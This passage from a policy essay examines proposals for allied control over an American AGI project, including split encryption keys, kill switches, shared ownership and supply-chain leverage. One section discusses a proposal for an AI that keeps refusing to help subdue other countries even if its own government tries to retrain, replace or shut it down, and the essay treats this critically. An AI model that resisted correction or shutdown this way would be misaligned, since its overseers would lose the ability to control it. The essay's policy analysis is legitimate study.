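The project would split the weights by encrypting them and giving each founder part of the key, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The standard way to divide a key like this is called secret sharing. In the simplest version, the key is the height where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person receives one point on the line. One point doesn't reveal the key, because infinitely many lines pass through it, but any two people can draw the line and read off the key. A more complicated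 curve can require six points out of nine.

This would protect a stored model well but a running model badly, because chips ordinarily have to decrypt the weights to use them, and half of the chips would be on American soil. Engineers can build hardware that keeps data hidden from the owner of the building, but a government with unlimited access to the machines would be unusually hard to keep out. A stolen copy would also be useful immediately, whereas Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might need a year to make a bomb, which would have given others some time to react.

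The kill switches are meant for that emergency. MacAskill would give the leaders of every founding member access to them, but does not specify whether one leader could act alone. If one could, New Zealand's leader could shut down the whole project over a dispute, as could a spy who had stolen New Zealand's codes.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a way for several countries to share the power to shut down data centres. Each country would hold a secret key and use it to sign messages to the data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. With nine key-holders and a minimum of four messages, any six could stop the data centres by withholding their messages, but five could not. If the United States cut the cables, the data centres would stop because no messages would reach them. To keep them running, it would have to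 alter the hardware that checked the messages or persuade three other countries to keep sending theirs.

A kill switch is also credible only if allied leaders would notice a takeover in time and be willing to stop machines that their own economies might depend on, while facing a very angry superpower. The switch would do little good if the United States had already copied the model elsewhere or used it to design new weapons. MacAskill suspects that the United States would reject shared kill switches anyway, and mentions a milder version in which each founder could destroy only the chips it owned.

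The draft treaty's timetable is another weakness. Members would negotiate a permanent agreement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members gained from waiting, but if AGI made the United States much stronger, its partners would negotiate from their weakest position.

### Making promises costly to break

Patell and Guest suggest several ways to make an American promise of restraint more believable. In their model, an aggressive state keeps its promise only if it would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking it. To increase what it would lose, the United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them over the internet. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked someone.

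The United States might be able to take the chips back by force. If it has a chance q of doing so, its expected loss is only (1 − q)m, and it keeps the promise only if

(1 − q)m ≥ V

If V is 20 and there is a 50% chance of recovering the chips, the deposit has to be worth 40. The power shift problem affects both sides of this formula, because AGI could make the prize larger and force easier to use.

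Patell and Guest also consider a penalty that would take effect without a decision by other states, such as an automatic cut in power to military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. They compare it to the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A penalty severe enough to deter a dominant country would also make a false alarm disastrous.

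Other measures would make an attack impossible instead of deterring it. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only after its owner has been attacked. It would have to determine who had attacked whom, and both sides would try to trick it. An American missile that switches itself off over Chinese territory would have a simpler task, because it only has to detect its own location. But China would still have to believe that the United States had no secret weapons without such limits.

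Some of their more conventional proposals, such as giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action, might also reassure Americans. These would need careful wording to cover attacks by AI-designed weapons, which might involve no soldiers and end within hours. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress applied to combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

### AI that refuses to subdue other countries

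Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, proposes building a limit on misuse into the AI itself. He advises middle powers such as Britain and Japan to first keep as much economic and military leverage as they can. If that fails, he says, they should use what they have left to insist that superintelligence refuse to help the United States or China subdue them. The United States could still become far richer than its allies, but its AI would not attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. Davidson thinks this might not be a great sacrifice for the United States, since conquering its allies is not an important goal of American policy.

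Davidson also says the promise might be unacceptable. For it to be binding, the AI would have to keep refusing even if the American government tried to retrain it, switch it off, replace it or bomb its data centres. The United States would in effect have handed military and political power to an AI permanently, which he says might "seem insane to the US". Allies would also find the promise very hard to verify. As well as inspecting how developers had trained the AI, they would have to work out whether people and other AI systems could overpower it, which he compares to predicting the winner of a civil war.

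Patell and Guest add that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the usual training that makes it refuse requests. They also warn that a model that would never attack Britain might still help to build one that would. Training each model to pass its limits on to the next might prevent this, but it could also make mistakes permanent.

A weaker version seems more useful, in which developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published rules they train a model to follow. A president could order them to remove it, but carrying out the order would take time and involve people who might object or leak it. MacAskill's treaty similarly calls for limits to keep the AI from being loyal to one country or person. Davidson urges allies to demand such rules early, because their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

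### Shares instead of vetoes

Bostrom would rely on property rights instead of a new treaty organisation. In the fullest version of his model, one American company would develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world. Some shares might carry one vote, others ten or a thousand. Even rival governments could buy large stakes, perhaps up to 20% each. Bostrom hopes they would feel less need to race or attack if they owned part of the leading project.

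He argues that this would be fairer than a nationalised American project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He puts the Gini index of ownership, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, at about 0.96 for a national project and 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shares. That is a small improvement, and the index measures only how ownership is distributed, not who could stop the American government from misusing the project.

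The host government would keep great power over the company. It could ban products, restrict exports, demand priority for its own orders, and limit foreign investors' votes. Bostrom accepts that investors might reasonably fear that they would own their property only in name. AGI would be a tempting target for seizure because it would have enormous profits and few employees to defend it. He suggests protections such as treaties, data centres and weights held abroad, and remote shutdown.

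He also expects influential American investors to oppose a seizure, much as mining companies in unstable countries take on prominent local families as partners. Their opposition would be more useful against a government that wanted to take everyone's shares than against one that took only foreigners' shares, since the remaining American owners might gain from the latter. The ban of June 2026, which cut off foreign users without touching anyone's property, suggests that the government could exclude foreigners without taking their shares. Shares would therefore give allies a better claim to income than to use or control.

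### Slow, leaky, or a monopoly for nine

Joint control could slow the project. If Chinese models are three to eight months behind, a two-month argument among the founders over one release would use up a quarter to two-thirds of the lead. MacAskill lists falling behind competitors among the disadvantages of his plan, but he also hopes the project will have a longer lead and wants it to use that lead to pause at dangerous moments. The United States could make routine decisions alone, so most delays would affect the decisions that partners had most reason to want to delay.

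Leaks are a more serious objection. Bostrom notes that staff from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, would be hard to guard against spies. A reader of Forethought's earlier Intelsat paper thought it might be impossible to stop the technology from spreading through a multilateral project. Forethought replied that membership could be small, that contractors could face strict security rules, and that founders would hold only encrypted pieces of the weights. This is safer than giving each member government a full copy, but anyone who can help run the model or design the next one will still have knowledge that spies would want.

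Even a project that kept its secrets and bound the United States could be dangerous to everyone else. The nine founders would hold 67% of the shares, so if the United States and its partners agreed, they could pass any major decision without another country's support. They would also decide which countries were in good standing, and so which could trade in AI at all. Indonesia, the world's fourth most populous country, would receive about 0.2% of the shares for free, while a seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment.

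MacAskill concedes that this is unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. He is also unsure whether concentrating so much power would be better than leaving AGI to well-regulated private companies. Nine governments are less likely to agree to abuse AGI against one another's citizens than one government is to do so alone. But they might find it much easier to agree on terms that favoured all nine over a country outside the group, such as Indonesia.

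## Can dependence on allied inputs hold an agreement together?

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have seats in MacAskill's project mainly because the United States needs what their companies make. A determined American government could ignore the project's voting rules, but it might hesitate if doing so meant losing those supplies. The risk of losing them would restrain the United States only while it needed them, and AGI might end that need.

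Three inputs would be especially hard to replace. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features onto silicon. TSMC produces nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. The high-bandwidth memory inside those chips comes mostly from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips, all American, used more than 90% of this memory by value, Epoch AI found. If Korean deliveries stopped, these companies could divert very little memory from other industries, though they would still have Micron.

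### Chips delivered and chips on order

Allies can stop supplying an AGI project with new chips, spare parts and servicing, but the chips already in American data centres will keep working whatever the allies decide. That stock is large, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

Even so, a cut-off would soon matter, because the industry is growing so fast. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. When sales grow at a steady rate for several years, total computing power ends up growing at about the same rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the total grew 2.6-fold over a year.

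Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power, and its total grows 2.5-fold a year. It would have 250 units after one year and 625 after two. If its allies stopped all deliveries today, it would still have 100 units, which is 40% of what it would otherwise have had after one year and 16% after two.

These percentages assume that old chips keep working and that the leader has no reserves and makes no chips itself. The table shows what happens if we relax two of these assumptions.

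| Time since the cut-off | Complete cut-off | Complete cut-off, and 9% of chips fail each year | Leader makes a fifth of its new chips at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 40% | 36% | 52% |
| Two years | 16% | 13% | 33% |
| Three years | 6% | 5% | 25% |

Chip failures have little effect on the leader's share. The 9% failure rate comes from a Meta study cited in Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem*, and it may be too high for well-run data centres. The blogger Sean Goedecke describes a group of well-cooled processors, over 95% of which still worked after three years. Domestic production matters much more, because in the long run the leader's share can't fall below the fraction of new chips it makes for itself.

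A complete cut-off is also unlikely. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. American companies would probably find it easier than Chinese buyers to get around a ban, because they design most of these chips and have data centres in many countries.

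The example understates the damage in one respect, because newer chips are much better at running AI agents than their raw computing power suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. A leader that missed a year of growth at that rate would have 22% of the capacity it had expected.

### The same threat before and after AGI

Suppose that building AGI takes 500 units of computing power and the leader now has 100. If its allies keep up deliveries, it reaches 500 in about 21 months. If they cut it off today, it has only a fifth of what it needs. If they wait two years, it has 625 units and has already built AGI. Either cut-off leaves the leader, a year later, with 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had, but only the early one keeps it from building AGI.

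Better software weakens even the early threat. Suppose that each year developers also learn to get the same result with a third of the computing. The leader would then need about ten months to build AGI with deliveries and about eighteen without them, so the cut-off would delay it by eight months. That is still a serious threat while China is close behind, since the longest estimate of China's lag that Ferren cited is eight months. Davidson's plan for Forethought relies on the race being this close. He thinks it is unclear which country would get to superintelligence first, so the United States needs its allies' help to beat China. If the United States were three years ahead, it could easily tolerate an eight-month delay.

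After AGI, the leader can use the chips it already has to work on ending its dependence on allied inputs. If it can run a million artificial workers when the allies stop deliveries, it can still run a million a year later, instead of the 2.5 million it had expected. A million engineers working around the clock might be enough to replace the missing inputs, or to design weapons that frighten the allies into resuming deliveries. The allies lose their leverage once the leader can do either, which could be a few months or many years after it builds AGI.

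Winter-Levy and his co-authors conclude that leverage at supply-chain chokepoints is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most. In their Chokepoint World scenario, where progress is fast and the American lead is large, they think it may be the best option for some countries. But fast progress shortens how long the leverage lasts. If progress were slow, the United States might need Dutch machines for decades, though its allies would also have less to fear.

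Allies could try to control some of the existing stock of chips as well as the flow of new ones. Kill switches would let them do this, if the United States ever agreed to them. A more ordinary method is to host some of the chips, and Davidson suggests that allies build secure data centres with American AI companies in return for guaranteed access. If allied countries hosted a fifth of the leader's 100 units, cutting off supply and seizing those chips would leave the leader with 80 units, or 32% of what it would otherwise have had a year later.

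### How quickly could the United States replace its suppliers?

TSMC is investing heavily in factories in Arizona, although Belfield notes that it plans to keep its most advanced production in Taiwan. Moving a factory to America mostly changes which ally it depends on. A factory in Arizona can keep producing if ships stop leaving Taiwan, but it still needs spare parts and engineers from the Dutch company ASML. A 165-ton lithography machine with thousands of precisely aligned parts probably cannot run for years without its maker's help, as a chip in a data centre can. Dutch leverage may therefore outlast Taiwan's. However, ASML has thousands of employees in the United States, and a desperate US government could order them to keep the machines running until the parts ran out.

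A stockpile of chips would be expensive. In the example, replacing one year's deliveries would take a reserve of 150 units, more than the leader's whole stock. Those chips would sit unused while AI companies said they could not buy enough, and better ones would go on sale every year. Stockpiling spare parts, chemicals and memory would cost less and might keep American factories running for some months.

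Allies can also lose their leverage by using it. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up its own suppliers (Liu 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). A threat to cut off supplies to the United States would similarly give Congress a reason to pay for American replacements, even if the allies never carried it out.

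China's experience suggests that advanced chips are much harder to replace than chemicals. Four years after the United States began restricting China's supply of chips, China had obtained only about 10% of the computing power added since 2022, including the chips it made itself. Huawei, its leading chip designer, accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. The United States would start from a better position, because it designs the best chips and makes much of the equipment used in chip factories. But it would still need to replace ASML's machines, which China has not managed to do despite years of trying.

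AGI might help design a lithography machine as good as ASML's, but even if that took only a month, people or robots would still have to grind the mirrors, test prototypes and build a factory around the result. TSMC announced its Arizona factory in May 2020 and began full production there in late 2024. Even if AGI halved that time, the United States would wait more than two years for new chips, and by then the cut-off would have left it with less than 16% of the computing power it had expected. Software is a quicker way around the problem. If AGI found ways to do the same work with a tenth of the computing power, it would make up for two and a half years of missing deliveries without anyone having to build anything.

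Allies may have more to offer than chips. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, in an interview with Reed (2026), points out that an AI that designs a cancer drug still needs someone to test it and a plant to make it. Robots and weapons need factories too. He thinks Europeans, Japanese and South Koreans are good at finding these bottlenecks. If AGI makes thinking abundant, whatever can't be done by thinking alone should become more valuable, at least for a while.

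How long this dependence lasts varies with the goods. Vaccines get used up and batteries wear out, so the buyer has to return for more. A delivered robot adds to the buyer's stock, and robots that can build other robots would end the need for foreign suppliers faster than any other good. The allies also face strong competition from China in robotics. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites International Federation of Robotics figures showing that China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and had about 4.5 times as many in use as Japan. The United States might refuse Chinese robots for security reasons, but it would then have a strong reason to make its own. Leicht expects the United States to want to re-industrialise and cut its allies out.

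### Would the allies carry out the threat?

Taiwan supplies the most valuable input, but it is in a position like the one Britain was in with its uranium in 1947. If Taiwan stopped sending chips to the United States, it would weaken the country it expects to defend it against China. Japan and South Korea also rely on American forces. The Netherlands is further from China and has a monopoly, so it could probably threaten to withhold supplies more freely, though it too depends on the United States through NATO.

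The allies' machines also contain American technology. ASML makes the light source for its lithography machines in San Diego, and American export rules apply to some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. The United States could therefore stop ASML from making new machines almost as surely as the Dutch could stop the United States from receiving them. American companies also supply much of the software that engineers use to design chips. If both sides carried out their threats, nobody would get many new chips, and the United States would still have most of the existing ones.

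An ally that threatens to leave needs an alternative project. Belfield suggests a joint project without the United States. It could combine Dutch and East Asian chip suppliers, researchers from Britain and Canada, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. It might compete with an American project, and would at least slow one down by taking away its supplies. Belfield calls this very much a second-best option. He doubts that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could pay for their own defence if the United States withdrew its protection, or that Britain and France would extend their nuclear umbrellas to Asia.

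Leicht estimates that a group of allies would need about $500 billion over four years to build their own frontier model, and another $100 billion for every six months they delay. They could afford it. Five American technology companies expected to spend over $700 billion in 2026 alone, largely on AI. But the allies' finance ministries would have to borrow for a risky project with no obvious customers, and Leicht thinks they probably won't build one. In 2024, Belfield cited reports that the European Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years. By July 2026, the Commission was offering up to €10 billion of public money for large computing centres and hoped investors would add €20 billion.

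Such a project would also need American help. Leicht estimates that it would take about three million chips of the kind Nvidia sells, which the United States could refuse to export. The project's researchers would be much slower without American coding agents, the AI systems that now do much of the programming at leading companies. The United States could also retaliate in unrelated areas, by imposing tariffs, sharing less intelligence or reducing its help to Ukraine. Even Noetra, a Japanese initiative to build AI for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, about 1% of Leicht's estimate, which leaves it exposed to American export decisions.

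Davidson proposes instead that if the United States denied its allies frontier AI and China offered it, the allies should be willing to sell China their chips and chipmaking machines. He concedes that this is far outside what governments would currently consider. The United States would fear this threat more than an allied project, because the sales would strengthen the only country close to catching up.

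A deal with China would have the same flaw as relying on the United States. China could stop sharing once it had the machines it needed, and by then the allies would have given up American protection. Japan and Taiwan would depend for their security on the country they most fear. The idea is less absurd for the Netherlands, but American export rules would probably still stop ASML from selling its best machines to China.

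A less drastic alternative for allies is to use Chinese open-weight models. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best of them, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. An ally with such a model would suffer less if it lost access to American ones, so it could bargain a little harder. It would need enough chips to run the model, and the fallback would lose much of its value if the gap widened.

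Allies could also make a smaller threat, to serve other customers first. AI companies want more chips than they can get, so suppliers already have to decide whom to prioritize. If the leader received a fifth fewer new chips, it would have 220 units after a year instead of 250. This threat is easier to believe because the allies would still be selling most of their output to American customers, and the United States would have less reason to retaliate. But a leader about to gain a decisive advantage would hardly give up control of AGI to avoid a 12% loss.

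Brookings advises middle powers never to use their supplies as leverage, because doing so would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It would rather make mutual dependence more visible, so that both sides see a reason for restraint. That seems sensible while each side needs the other about equally, but once AGI reduced the leader's need for those supplies, it would also reduce the leader's reason for restraint.

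### Pax Silica

European governments had an opportunity to use their leverage in June 2026, when some of them joined Pax Silica, the American-led pact on AI supply chains. The pact's first members had signed its founding declaration in Washington on 11 December 2025, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. The European Union, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece joined in late June, Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported from a summit in Washington. The American ban on foreigners using Anthropic's newest models was still in force when they joined. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) said the pact would strengthen supply chains and create opportunities for European business.

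The Dutch government, which has the strongest chokepoint in the industry, promised closer cooperation on supplies while its citizens could not use the best American models. This is some evidence that allies do not automatically use another country's dependence on them to bargain, even when they have an obvious grievance. France had opposed joining Pax Silica. It called the pact an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

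A single episode can't show much more than that. The ban was less than two weeks old when the European Commission signed, and European governments must have begun discussing the pact earlier, since France had already had time to object. The declaration is not legally binding, so it did not oblige the Dutch to deliver any machines. European governments may also have bargained in private. The United States lifted the ban five days after the Commission signed, but we can't tell whether the signature had anything to do with it. Most importantly, the models were not AGI, and governments that tolerated losing them for 18 days might react very differently to losing AGI permanently.

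The United States has since tried to make the pact more demanding. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported on in August. The draft warned governments that they could not take part in both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Its immediate target seems to have been a new Chinese-led AI organisation, which Kazakhstan had joined while also belonging to Pax Silica. But the draft did not name China, and its wording could also cover an allied project of the kind Belfield describes. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

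In November the United States proposed turning Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. European governments objected to its vague definitions and feared it would limit their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Days later the United States and nine partners signed a declaration that set up five working groups but imposed no immediate trade restrictions, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* reported. So far, European governments have been more willing to argue over the pact's terms than to threaten to withhold what they supply.
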